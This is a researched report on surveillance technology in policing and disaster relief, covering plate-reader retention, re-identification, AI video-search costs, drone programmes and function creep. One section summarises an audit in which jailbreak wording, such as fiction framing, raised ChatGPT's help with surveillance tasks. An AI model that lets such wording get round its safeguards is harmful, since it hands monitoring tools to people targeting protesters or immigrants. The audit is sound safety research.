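### What thirty days of records contain

The longer the operator keeps the records, the more an abusive officer or an immigration agent can learn. A town with 100 cameras that each record 5,000 plates a day collects 500,000 records a day. The figure of 5,000 is close to the real average, since 20 billion plates a month across 120,000 cameras is about 5,500 per camera per day.

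| Retention period | Records held | What police can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | About 1,000 | Respond to an alert for a plate already on a hotlist |
| 24 hours | 500,000 | Retrace a car after a kidnapping reported the same day |
| 30 days | 15 million | Reconstruct a month of any driver's trips |

The first and last rows correspond to real rules or proposals. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, reports that Missouri now requires deletion within 30 days and that Wyoming lawmakers have considered a three-minute limit, both with exceptions for records tied to investigations.

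Deleting records after three minutes would leave most missing-person work intact when police already know the plate, because the system checks the hotlist as the car passes. It would prevent the Braselton chief from looking up where a car had been last week, although he could still put its plate on a hotlist. It would also hinder cases where police learn the plate late. If a parent reports a kidnapping two hours after it happened, the records of the car's first two hours on the road would already be gone. Keeping records for a day would cover many of those cases while storing one-thirtieth of the 15 million records.

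Long retention can also expose people's past travel, even when the search itself is proper. According to Reason Foundation, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock in April 2025 to locate a man with an outstanding warrant. The records also showed repeated legal trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and the deputies cited those trips as grounds for searching his car for drugs.

### Why a few sightings can single out a driver

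Police can usually look up the owner of a license plate. A town can replace each plate with a random code before giving the records to a traffic planner, but this protects drivers only if nobody can work out whose code is whose, which takes very little outside knowledge.

Suppose 100,000 cars produce the town's 500,000 daily records, so each car passes a camera five times a day. One camera records about 200 cars an hour. Someone who knows that a colleague drove past a certain camera between 8 and 9 on Monday morning has narrowed 100,000 cars to about 200. If journeys were random, only one car in 500 would also pass a second known camera at a second known hour, so on average 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 other cars would fit both sightings. A third sighting would almost certainly leave only the colleague's car. The code then reveals all the car's other sightings, about 150 a month.

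Real journeys aren't random. Neighbours leave for work at the same time along the same roads, so it may take more points to single someone out. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) measured how many, using 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the nearest phone mast. Four such points, chosen at random, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people, and two were enough for more than half. Records ten times coarser would still single out about four-fifths as many people.

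A town with 100 cameras would record a less distinctive trail for each person than the phone network did with its thousands of masts. But cameras record the time to the minute rather than the hour. The outside information needed to link a trail to a person is also easy to get from a parking receipt, a dated photograph or sharing an office.

Planners who want to know which roads clog during an evacuation need only the number of cars that passed each camera in each hour, not a trail of each car's movements. For 100 cameras over 30 days, that is 72,000 totals instead of 15 million records, and on all but the emptiest roads a total reveals nothing about any one driver.

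## What changes when machines do the watching

A computer can search licence-plate records in seconds because they are text, but until recently a person had to watch ordinary video to search it. A police force with a thousand cameras and ten viewers therefore never saw most of its footage. This shortage of viewers limited mass monitoring, regardless of what the law allowed.

### What it used to cost to follow someone

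Police tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device they had attached to it. When the US Supreme Court decided the case in 2012, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took so many agents that police would do it only in an unusually important investigation.

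Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on Alito's argument. They estimated that an FBI agent cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits, and a surveillance car $5 an hour to run. Following a car without being noticed takes about five agents in five cars, which costs $275 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $275.00 |
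| One car following a radio beeper hidden in the target's car | $105.30 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $0.36 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 |

Over the 28 days, the five cars cost $184,800 and the GPS device $240, which covers a subscription and four hours of work to fit and remove it. The beeper saved much less, because two agents still had to drive behind the suspect. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts should find a privacy violation whenever a new technique costs less than a tenth as much as the one it replaces. They admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

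Their prices are more than a decade old and exclude equipment and the time agents spend reviewing what they collect. Leaving out review time hardly matters for a GPS device, which produces a list of places and times. With video, reviewing is most of the work, so watching the footage remained expensive long after cameras became cheap to install.

### An hour of video at 2026 prices

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes in pictures and text together and answers in text, so a user can ask about a picture in ordinary words. Developers charge by the token, the small unit into which the model divides words and images.

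Suppose a program takes one frame from a camera every ten seconds, or 360 frames an hour, and asks a model to describe each one. According to Google's *Media resolution*, the company's recent Gemini models use 1,120 tokens for an image at the default setting. Assume another 100 tokens of instructions and an answer of 50 tokens per frame. The hour then takes 439,200 tokens of input and 18,000 of output. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists one of the cheaper models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens:

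0.4392 × $0.30 + 0.018 × $2.50 ≈ $0.13 + $0.05 = $0.18

Security guards in the United States earn a median of $18.28 an hour, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. That is about a hundred times the model's hourly cost. Watching one camera around the clock for a year would cost about $1,550 with the model and about $160,000 with guards.

The ratio depends heavily on the model and the setting. The table keeps the same assumptions about instructions and answers.

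| Model and setting | Cost per hour of video | Guard's pay as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, low detail, processed later in bulk | $0.04 | 425 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, default detail | $0.18 | 103 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, default detail | $1.59 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, default detail | $2.12 | 9 |

The estimate of $18.28 an hour understates the cost of a human guard, which biases the comparison against the machine. The wage figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) exclude overtime, extra pay for night shifts and the employer's cost for benefits. People who watch screens for a living may also earn more than the typical guard. The Bureau gives a median of $43,900 a year for gambling surveillance officers and investigators, about $21 an hour.

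Other omissions from this comparison make the machine look better. Guards usually watch several screens. One guard watching ten costs $1.83 per camera-hour, which cuts the machine's cost advantage at the default setting from a hundredfold to tenfold, though nobody can look closely at ten screens at once. A guard can also walk over and see what is wrong. The price list also leaves out the cameras, network and storage, and the engineers who connect them to the model.

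Checking alerts can cost more than the model. A system of 1,000 cameras, each sampled every ten seconds, would produce 8.64 million frames a day. If the model wrongly flagged one frame in a thousand and a person needed 30 seconds to dismiss each, the checking would take 72 hours a day and cost about $1,300 in guards' pay, compared with $4,200 for the model. At one wrong flag in a hundred, checking would cost $13,000 a day, three times as much as the model. Human attention would then limit surveillance again, but at a much larger number of cameras.

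Sampling every ten seconds also misses things. A pedestrian covers about 14 metres between frames and may appear in only one, while a car at city speed covers about 140 metres and will often appear in none. An operator can sample more often by sending the footage as video, for which Google's models use only 70 tokens per frame. At one frame per second, the input costs about eight cents an hour. Google considers 70 tokens enough for most descriptions of scenes and actions but recommends 280 for reading dense text or seeing small details, which raises the input cost to about 30 cents an hour.

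None of these figures measures accuracy. A low price per frame doesn't help a searcher if the model misses the person, and a model that does well on clear street scenes may fail in smoke or darkness, as the rescue detectors did.

### Searching video by description

A conventional detector recognises only the categories that its developers labelled, such as person, car or smoke. To find red jackets, somebody has to collect pictures of them and retrain the detector, or write a colour rule as the makers of LOC8 did. A vision-language model is trained on an enormous number of pictures paired with text, so a user can type in a new category and try it immediately.

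The program can do this by running the model on every frame for each new question, at about the cost worked out above each time. Or it can convert each frame once into a list of numbers that represents its content, much as face-matching software makes a template. It then converts the typed description into numbers of the same kind and returns the frames whose numbers are closest. After the first conversion, each new search costs very little, so an operator can look through old footage for something nobody had thought of when the camera recorded it.

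Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash* (February 2026) reports that recent AI has made large amounts of video easier to search, cross-reference and keep. Written descriptions also take up far less space than the video. The 18,000 tokens per hour in the example take up roughly 80 kilobytes, so an operator could delete a year of footage from a camera and keep a searchable description of it in less than a gigabyte.

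Suppose a child goes missing at a street festival. Her parents say she was wearing a yellow raincoat and red boots, and an officer types that description into software that searches every camera in the area. It returns a dozen pictures. The officer recognises her in one, sees which way she was walking and disregards the pictures of the other eleven children. The police did not need her face on file, and the search may have saved them an hour of calling shopkeepers.

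The next day the same officer searches the same cameras for people carrying a "No Kings" placard, and the software returns 4,000 pictures. In both searches, the software compares a description of a person's clothing or belongings with each frame. The officer wanted one person from the first search and discarded the other matches, but the second search is meant to find everyone who matches. Even a correct match may then put someone who has broken no law on a list of protesters.

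A supplier could block searches for placards, but it would struggle to write a list of forbidden words that doesn't also block rescue searches. Protesters in Hong Kong adopted the yellow umbrella as their symbol in 2014, for example, but a lost child may also be carrying one. The number of results and what the operator does with them are better signs of monitoring than the wording of the query.

The operator can identify a person holding a placard by following them from camera to camera until they reach a parked car with a readable plate, or by running the clearest picture of them through face matching.

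### Asking an AI assistant for help

AI can also reduce the work of building such a system. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), an audit published in October, tested how readily the most widely used chatbot would help. The test used 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing monitoring software, inferring private facts such as health or immigration status, and censorship. Half were plain questions, and the other half used jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety rules, such as presenting it as fiction.

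Hussain entered each request in a new session on the public website between March and May 2026, without logging in, and then read every answer to judge whether it gave substantive help.

| Type of request | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 33 of 55 (60%) |
| Plain request, with refusals retried after adding a jailbreak phrase | 41 of 55 (75%) |
| Request written as a jailbreak | 40 of 55 (73%) |

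ChatGPT helped least often with requests involving disinformation and censorship, at 8 of 18. It helped most often, at 11 of 12, with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, although a combination can be more intrusive than any of its parts. Of the 40 jailbreak requests that succeeded, 35 produced an answer that didn't mention law or ethics or suggest a less invasive method. In a few other cases, ChatGPT declined but still supplied working code for a narrower version of the task.

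Hussain developed the requests by trial and error against the same chatbot, and points out that results from any such set apply only to that set, so the 60 per cent does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The plain and jailbreak requests also covered different tasks, so the difference between 60 and 73 per cent does not show how much jailbreaks help. One person judged all the answers, though two AI models agreed with that person's judgements 85 to 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI does not disclose which model version the public website uses, so others cannot repeat the test exactly.

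It is harder to judge how harmful the help was. Some requests described covert monitoring or political targets, but others could have come from an engineer designing airport security, and a chatbot that refused those would be less useful for legitimate work. Hussain agrees that much of the information is already available in manuals and forums, but argues that the danger comes from a chatbot gathering it in one place and adapting it to the user's situation. That would matter most to a small agency or a poor state without its own engineers. The audit shows that the chatbot often helped, but it did not compare the answers with web search results, so it does not show how much the chatbot's help adds.

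In at least one known case, accounts that OpenAI linked to China used ChatGPT to debug a tool meant to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations. OpenAI banned the accounts in February 2025.

### Cameras, software and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measures how automated surveillance affects protest in China. It combines 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with records of facial-recognition companies' government contracts, drawn from a set of almost three million government contracts.

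The study first found that unrest leads police to buy more facial recognition software. When a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, had more unrest than usual in one quarter, its police bought more of the software in the next. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, went with an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hired worked at desks instead of on patrol.

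It is difficult to tell whether the software works because police buy most of it where protests are common. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which officials don't control. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility affected whether people elsewhere protested too. The researchers could then compare how prefectures with more and less police software reacted to similar conditions.

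Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition technology. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had bought more of both the software and the cameras, the effect fell by at least half. More cameras without the software made no detectable difference, as one would expect if unwatched footage does little to stop people gathering.

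Beraja and colleagues also tested other explanations for their result. Facial recognition bought by bodies outside the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run prefectures. Earlier unrest did not explain the result, which barely changed when they accounted for police hiring.

Although the weather was random, the purchases weren't, and a police force that buys face-matching software may become harsher in other ways at the same time. The estimate for software alone is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The unrest data come from news reports in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded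 broadcaster, are very similar. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The contracts also don't record how police used what they bought.

The study also can't separate the ways the software might reduce protest. Police may have detained organisers beforehand, or people may have censored themselves, staying at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them.

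### Self-censorship

Much of the evidence on self-censorship concerns reading and searching online, where researchers can count what people look at. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell by roughly a fifth, and an upward trend turned into a decline. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier had probably raised interest in terrorism temporarily, so some of the fall may be that interest fading.

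Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, partly addressed that problem by comparing different Google searches over the same period. They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskier terms fell relative to the others. That comparison is stronger, but findings about searches may not apply to street protests.

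Both studies measured reactions to a revelation that filled the news for weeks. People may react less to a camera they pass every day, or stop noticing it. The Chinese study measured how people behaved in public places, but not why. Together, the studies make it likely that surveillance discourages some lawful activity, but they do not show how much effect a particular camera network or drone programme would have.

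### Survivors who avoid help

Relief agencies depend on people coming forward, so fear of surveillance could lead to deaths even if the equipment works perfectly. Before Hurricane Irma reached Florida in 2017, the sheriff of Polk County announced that officers would check identity documents at shelters. Anyone with an outstanding warrant would be taken to jail, which gave some people a reason to stay in a house that might flood.

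Fear of this kind is common among immigrants. After Hurricane Harvey struck Texas the same year, the Kaiser Family Foundation and the Episcopal Health Foundation surveyed people in the affected counties. Nearly half of the immigrants whose homes had been damaged worried that seeking help would draw attention to their own or a relative's immigration status. The survey did not show how many people went without help because of this worry.

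Welfare programmes provide better evidence on behaviour. In *Fear and the Safety Net*, Alsan and Yang studied Secure Communities, a programme that checked the fingerprints of people arrested by local police against immigration records. The government introduced it county by county, so they could compare places before and after it began. Enrolment in food assistance and subsidised health insurance fell among Hispanic citizens, who could not themselves be deported, and fell most in households that included non-citizens.

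Neither the survey nor the welfare study involved drones or cameras, and people may behave differently in a flood than when filling in a form. It is still unknown how many survivors would hide from a rescue drone because they took it for a police one. But Alsan and Yang also found a weaker response in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. This suggests that people consider who may receive their details as well as who is asking for them.

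## How systems move between relief and monitoring

Survivors have reason to wonder where their details will end up, because agencies often use equipment and records for purposes they did not have in mind when they acquired them. This is called function creep, and it isn't always harmful. Police may find a lost child with a drone they bought to chase stolen cars, and soldiers can use a spy plane to map earthquake damage. But the people who approved the original use may never get to consider the new one.

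### Drones that answer emergency calls

Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first drone-as-first-responder programme in the United States in 2018. US pilots must normally keep their drones in sight, so an officer who wants to fly one across a city from a desk needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency granted 976 waivers for such programmes between 2018 and April 2025 (Lipton, 2026, *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*). It then simplified the application and, according to the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, issued more than 950 in the next eight months, which raised the monthly average from about 12 to about 120.

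The FAA's old waiver procedure slowed the spread of police drones, although nobody designed it to protect privacy. The FAA asks whether a drone might hit an aircraft, so a waiver does not determine what the camera may film or how long police may keep the video.

Departments send the drones to very different calls. In August 2024, New York police used infrared cameras to find three armed intruders holding residents in a Queens house, then arrested the intruders. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones can leave any of three docking stations in as little as 20 seconds. FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026) reports that police there have used them to find fleeing suspects, while firefighters use them to assess a call before committing equipment.

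An analysis by the trade magazine Government Technology, cited by EFF, found that Chula Vista's drones also often answered low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. People outside the police can check the flights only because Chula Vista publishes a log of them. WIRED magazine analysed the log in 2024 and found that roughly one in ten flights had no stated purpose and matched no emergency call.

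Police drones can handle some minor calls alone, which frees officers for other work. Brandon Karr, who started the drone programme in Pearland, Texas, says that drones there arrive three to six minutes before officers and can settle about a quarter of emergency calls on their own. Some people may also prefer a drone overhead to a patrol car at the door. However, this means that police film scenes where no officer was needed.

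Idle equipment encourages departments to use emergency drones for routine work. By DJI's figures, a docked drone could make about 22 flights a day. If a town has two emergencies a day in which an aerial view would help, the drone could make 20 more flights at little extra cost, whereas an officer who goes to a noise complaint is unavailable for anything else. A department that justified buying the drone for emergencies therefore has good reason to find work for the other 20 flights.

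### San Francisco's practice and its policy

San Francisco police used drones in ways their written rules did not mention. In March 2024, voters approved Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom to use new technology. A state law, AB 481, still classed drones as military equipment and required a city's elected governing body to approve the purposes police may use them for. Tu, in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*, accuses the department of acquiring its drones in May 2024 without the public process the state law requires.

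Later in 2024 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved a list of uses that included vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations. The list did not include patrol, according to the *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12* (2026) from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office.

Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the police accepted a $9.4 million donation to expand their drone programme and add ten launch sites. They were using the drones to look for missing people, read licence plates and monitor crowds. The flight log for August 2025 lists 94 incidents, including robberies and vandalism.

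The department counted about 1,122 drone deployments in 2025, and the stated purposes included patrols. The Public Defender's Office compares that total with the roughly 350 deployments that the approved policy allowed. But the total also includes training and simulations, so it does not show how many deployments were patrols.

The Public Defender's Office objects to drone patrols because they reverse the usual order of an investigation. An emergency call gives police a reason to fly, a place to look and a point at which to stop. On patrol, the drone goes up first and the operator then looks for something to investigate. Even a ten-minute patrol lacks the limits that make a search targeted. Several other Californian police forces, including Chula Vista's, rule out patrol flights.

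In February 2026 the San Francisco Police Department proposed a much broader rule. Its draft *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) would allow drones "in any situation in which an SFPD member may be deployed", apart from listed exceptions. A department can send an officer almost anywhere, so the exceptions would be the main limit.

The police do have democratic backing. Voters passed Proposition E, and in mid-2026, after the flights had taken place, the supervisors unanimously approved the department's annual report for 2025 and continued use of the drones as the report described it. The Public Defender's Office argues that state law requires an ordinance in advance, and that a later resolution is not enough. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, also conclude that the department's drone use has outpaced its documented policy.

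The city's Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, postponed its vote on the order in September after community groups objected. 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026) reports that members pressed for more public involvement at that meeting and that one spoke of a "hostile federal government". *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that the order advanced by five votes to one in October but still needs the supervisors' approval. In November, *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) described vague and missing entries in the flight records, which make it harder for the supervisors or anyone else to check what the drones do.

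San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026), an article opposing the expansion of drone use, reports that on June 9 the city also cleared its public works department to use drones to catch people dumping rubbish. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes growing opposition at policy hearings across California.

### Wider access, new features and lasting powers

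Outsiders can gain access to a system without anyone deciding to let them in. In July 2026, WIRED reported that a sharing link had left live video from San Francisco's police drones open, with no login, for about six months. The link exposed thermal images, locations, and footage of detentions and homeless people. A police captain told the commission that the department had closed the gap but did not know whether anyone else had used it.

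A supplier can also add a new use to a product after selling it. EFF reports that in 2025 Flock turned its drones into flying licence-plate readers, a change that needs very little extra software. A city that bought a drone to reach car crashes sooner could then log the plates of cars the drone passes on the way. The council may have approved a camera without considering a plate database, and the drone looks the same after the change.

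Emergency powers can outlast the emergency that prompted them. Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act. Section 215 let investigators demand business records in terrorism and foreign-intelligence cases. The National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, as Edward Snowden revealed. Congress had set Section 215 to expire at the end of 2005 but kept voting to renew it, and it lapsed only in March 2020, more than 14 years after the original expiry date.

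### Border drones over floods and protests

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flies unarmed versions of the Predator B, a large military drone. It acquired them to watch the country's borders and has also used them to map floods in North Dakota. On May 29, 2020, CBP flew one over Minneapolis during protests over a police officer's murder of George Floyd four days earlier. In June 2025 it flew Predators over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. CBP said the Los Angeles flights supported federal officers, including ICE officers, and that it was not monitoring activity protected by the First Amendment.

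A U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone that maps a flood can film a protest without modification. It flies high, stays up for many hours and can send live video to whoever requests it. Since CBP already owns the aircraft and employs the crews, switching from one use to the other takes a request from another agency and a new flight plan.

Drone footage can reach agencies that didn't fly the drones. Choi-Fitzpatrick reports in *Drone surveillance can help hold governments accountable* that the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, made at least 270 hours of footage from the 2020 protests available to other federal agencies and local police forces. A cheap AI model could now search all of it for about $49, at 18 cents per hour of footage. Any agency that kept a copy can now search it in ways that were impractical when the drones flew.

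### Military systems in relief work

Equipment also moves from war to relief. The Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that the US Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, can fly for more than 32 hours at an altitude of about 20 kilometres. In 2007 one helped crews fight wildfires in California. The military later used the aircraft to survey damage in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013.

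Monitoring takes more endurance than a damage survey, so a military drone can do relief work more easily than a relief drone can do military surveillance. Military drones are seldom the cheapest choice, though. In the mid-2010s a Global Hawk cost roughly $15,000 an hour to fly, while a foam mapping drone cost about $25,000 to buy. The Swiss non-profit Drone Adventures used such drones to map parts of the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan. Disaster relief alone would hardly justify buying a fleet of Global Hawks, but once the Air Force owned the aircraft, a week of relief flights was easy to justify.

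In 2014 UN peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo offered to share information from their surveillance drones with aid groups. Thirteen international organisations responded that they regarded the drones as military assets and would use them only as a last resort. They feared that residents would associate aid workers with one side in the war. The military also set the flight schedule, so the pictures covered the places of most interest to commanders rather than those with the greatest need. The UN's humanitarian coordination office advised aid groups to use drones only in natural disasters.

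Software can also move between military use and relief. Maven began as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone video and grew into a system that combines many sources of data, with software from the American company Palantir. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024, the military reportedly used Maven to coordinate relief. *The 'Humanitarian Halo' When Tech Sells One Stack for Aid and War* (Patel and Bennett, 2026) cites a Reuters report from March 2026 that the Pentagon would give Maven stable long-term funding. According to Reuters, Maven also identifies potential targets and had supported thousands of strikes in the preceding weeks. Relief coordinators and targeting officers both need to know what is where, how recent the information is and which unit is closest.

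### Aid contracts and biometric records

The UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir in 2019, arguing that combining its data would help it move food and cash more efficiently. Human rights and humanitarian groups objected to linking a relief agency with a company that also works for intelligence and immigration authorities. Patel and Bennett concede that nothing in the case shows that food-aid data reached anyone choosing military targets. They worry that if the agency depends on Palantir's software, it will find it hard to leave when the company's other work becomes a problem.

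Access can also stop suddenly. In March 2025 the US government temporarily disabled Ukraine's access to Maxar satellite images on a government platform. Commercial satellites also provide images for damage maps, so a relief agency that depends on a supplier could lose access during a disaster because of a dispute it has no part in.

In Afghanistan, the Taliban gained control of the state's biometric systems when they took Kabul in August 2021. The United States and its allies had helped the previous government collect fingerprints, iris scans and photographs for identity cards and for army and police payrolls, partly to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist. Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 that the Taliban could use these systems to find opponents and might already have done so in some cases. Without any change to the database, payroll records collected to prove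 that soldiers existed could now be used to identify people who had fought the Taliban. A rule limiting the use of the data would have helped only if the new government had chosen to obey it.

People on the ground may also be unable to tell relief from war. Patel and Bennett cite a British surgeon who told the UK Parliament that patients in Gaza, including children, had described drones shooting them as they lay injured after an airstrike. Patel and Bennett ask how survivors of an attack could then tell whether an approaching drone had come to help or to shoot them.

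### Whether the tool is neutral

Officials often respond to such cases by saying that the user is responsible. The San Francisco Police Commission's *DGO 10.12 Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (2026) includes the city police department's replies to proposed changes, in which the department called the drone "merely a tool" and said it had no interest in using it to monitor protesters. The Public Defender's Office points out that police drones flew over the city's Pride celebrations for more than five hours in June 2024. Those flights might have been for crowd safety. However, the department's present intentions would not bind a future police chief.

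The claim that the technology is neutral is partly right, since the same thermal camera can find a hiker or a protester at night. Citizens also use drones to watch the state. When tens of thousands of Hungarians protested against a proposed internet tax, the government dismissed them as a small crowd, but Choi-Fitzpatrick and his students flew a cheap drone over the protest and took pictures that showed its true size. The tax did not go ahead. Activists at the Standing Rock protests against an oil pipeline in North Dakota also filmed from drones.

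Choi-Fitzpatrick's team collected about 15,000 news stories on non-governmental drone use over six years and found that spying and crime were rare. However, the study excluded government use by design, and news stories don't cover spying that nobody notices.

Citizens can film with the same drones as the state, but they do not have equal power, because the state also controls who may fly and where. Hungary's government passed a law against such filming, and police at Standing Rock shot drones down. EFF reports that the Trump administration barred private drones from flying within half a mile of any vehicle belonging to ICE or CBP. Later wording urges pilots to be cautious and warns that agencies may seize or destroy drones they consider a threat. Press-freedom lawyers are continuing a lawsuit against the FAA. Meanwhile, waivers let police fly drones far beyond the pilot's sight.

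#### What vision research is for

A different objection concerns the research behind the tools. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) examined papers from the leading computer-vision conference and the patents that cite them. *Nature* published the study in 2025. The researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and recorded the most specific kind of human data that each one targeted. For each category, the table adds a relief task that could fall into it.

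| Target of the technology | Papers | Patents | Relief task that could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, mostly faces | 35% | 27% | Matching a lost child's face in a shelter |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% | Finding a hiker from a drone |
| Places where people live or move | 18% | 16% | Rating damaged homes and blocked roads |
| Other traces of people, such as location | 1% | 5% | Locating a survivor from a posted photograph |
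| **All human data** | **90%** | **86%** | |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% | |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% | Spotting smoke in a forest |

Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, told Trinity College Dublin that the study had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance". The figures support a narrower conclusion, because they measure whether a technology can extract data about people, which rescue software must also do. The person detector in the Snowy Mountains search would count among the 90 per cent, as would most damage maps. The study does undermine the idea that vision research is mostly about things other than people and that a few bad users apply it to them.

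The researchers sampled ten pairs a year from the 2010s, each made up of a paper and a patent that cites it. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes papers that a patent later cited, and may not hold for the field as a whole. Companies patent what they hope to sell, which may tilt the sample towards work on faces and security. With 100 pairs, chance alone could move either total by six or seven percentage points. A patent also does not prove that anyone built the product or that a police force bought it.

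The study's best-known result is that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Most of that increase reflects growth in the number of papers cited in any patent, which rose 3.5-fold, from 664 to 2,327. The share of those papers cited in at least one surveillance patent rose 1.6-fold, from 50 to 79 per cent, making the total increase about 5.5-fold. A program counted a patent as surveillance if it contained any word from a list indicating human data, so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians could qualify.

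Its finding that many papers use "object" to cover people as well as things doesn't depend on those counts. One paper presents a better way to classify objects and never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure shows classes such as "person sitting" in tiny type. A buyer or regulator who reads only the text would not learn that the program detects people.

#### Reputation and categories

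Patel and Bennett use "dual use" to mean having both civil and military uses, and think the term makes the overlap sound accidental. They argue that companies build one general system, sell it to armies and aid agencies alike, and point to the aid work when critics object. They call this effect the "humanitarian halo". For example, Planet, a satellite company, runs a disaster-response programme and won a NATO monitoring contract in 2025. Such cases show that the same companies serve both markets, but it would take evidence about buyers and public opinion to show that the aid work wins military contracts or quietens critics. A company's motive also doesn't make its damage maps less useful to the people who need them.

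Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* traces the problem to the categories built into software. Suppose a drone display marks some shapes as "threat" and others as "civilian". Operators learn to look for these marks, trainers teach them, and after a few years they are part of standard procedure. An agency that borrows the software for a flood may then also adopt an army's idea of what deserves attention. Relief can distort categories as well. If a drone swarm directs help to the people it can see, someone with a need that sensors cannot measure may receive none.

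Longo also expects function creep to affect the rescuers. Some experimental systems measure an operator's brain activity, heart rate or eye movements and take over tasks when the operator seems tired. Managers could later use those readings to decide on promotions or discipline. Longo considers this a reasonable expectation based on a literature review, but does not claim it has already happened. The review is part of a Dutch project developing drone swarms for both soldiers and emergency crews, so its engineers must decide from the start which categories and records the two groups will share.

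## Dual-use analysis step by step

A council that is about to buy a drone, or an engineer who designs one system for both soldiers and rescuers, needs to know which features carry the risk before anyone relies on them. Dual-use analysis is a way of working that out. It developed around pathogens and chemicals and mostly uses "dual use" in the beneficial-and-harmful sense. Four frameworks together supply six steps that also fit surveillance systems:

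1. Choose the unit to analyse: a part, a whole system or a deployment.
2. List its uses and users.
3. Name the smallest addition that would turn the good use into the bad one.
4. Rate the severity, scale and ease of the bad use.
5. Rate how governable the item is.
6. Choose where to intervene.

### The unit, its uses and its users

The first two steps come mainly from *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge, 2009), which separates three kinds of item that people call dual use: research, technologies (the knowledge of how to make something) and artefacts (the things themselves). They need different controls. A government that fails to stop one sale of bomb-making fertiliser can still stop the next, but it cannot take back knowledge of how to make a weapon once that knowledge has spread.

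The useful units for analyzing surveillance technology are a part (such as a person detector), a system (such as a drone with its cameras and software) and a deployment (such as one police force flying that drone over one town under its own rules). Anyone can download a person detector, so a rule against detectors would burden volunteer rescuers and barely affect the police. A deployment has an owner, a place and a written policy, all of which a council can change.

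Jonathan Tucker, who edited the 2012 book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, looked beyond equipment for a similar reason. Earlier assessments of chemical and biological risks had concentrated on materials and hardware, but technology also includes people, processes and know-how. Michael Moodie's review of the book, the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, argues that if what people know matters more than what they have, the crucial factor is how they choose to use that knowledge. The police chief in Braselton had the same cameras as any other Flock customer but used them to track a former girlfriend.

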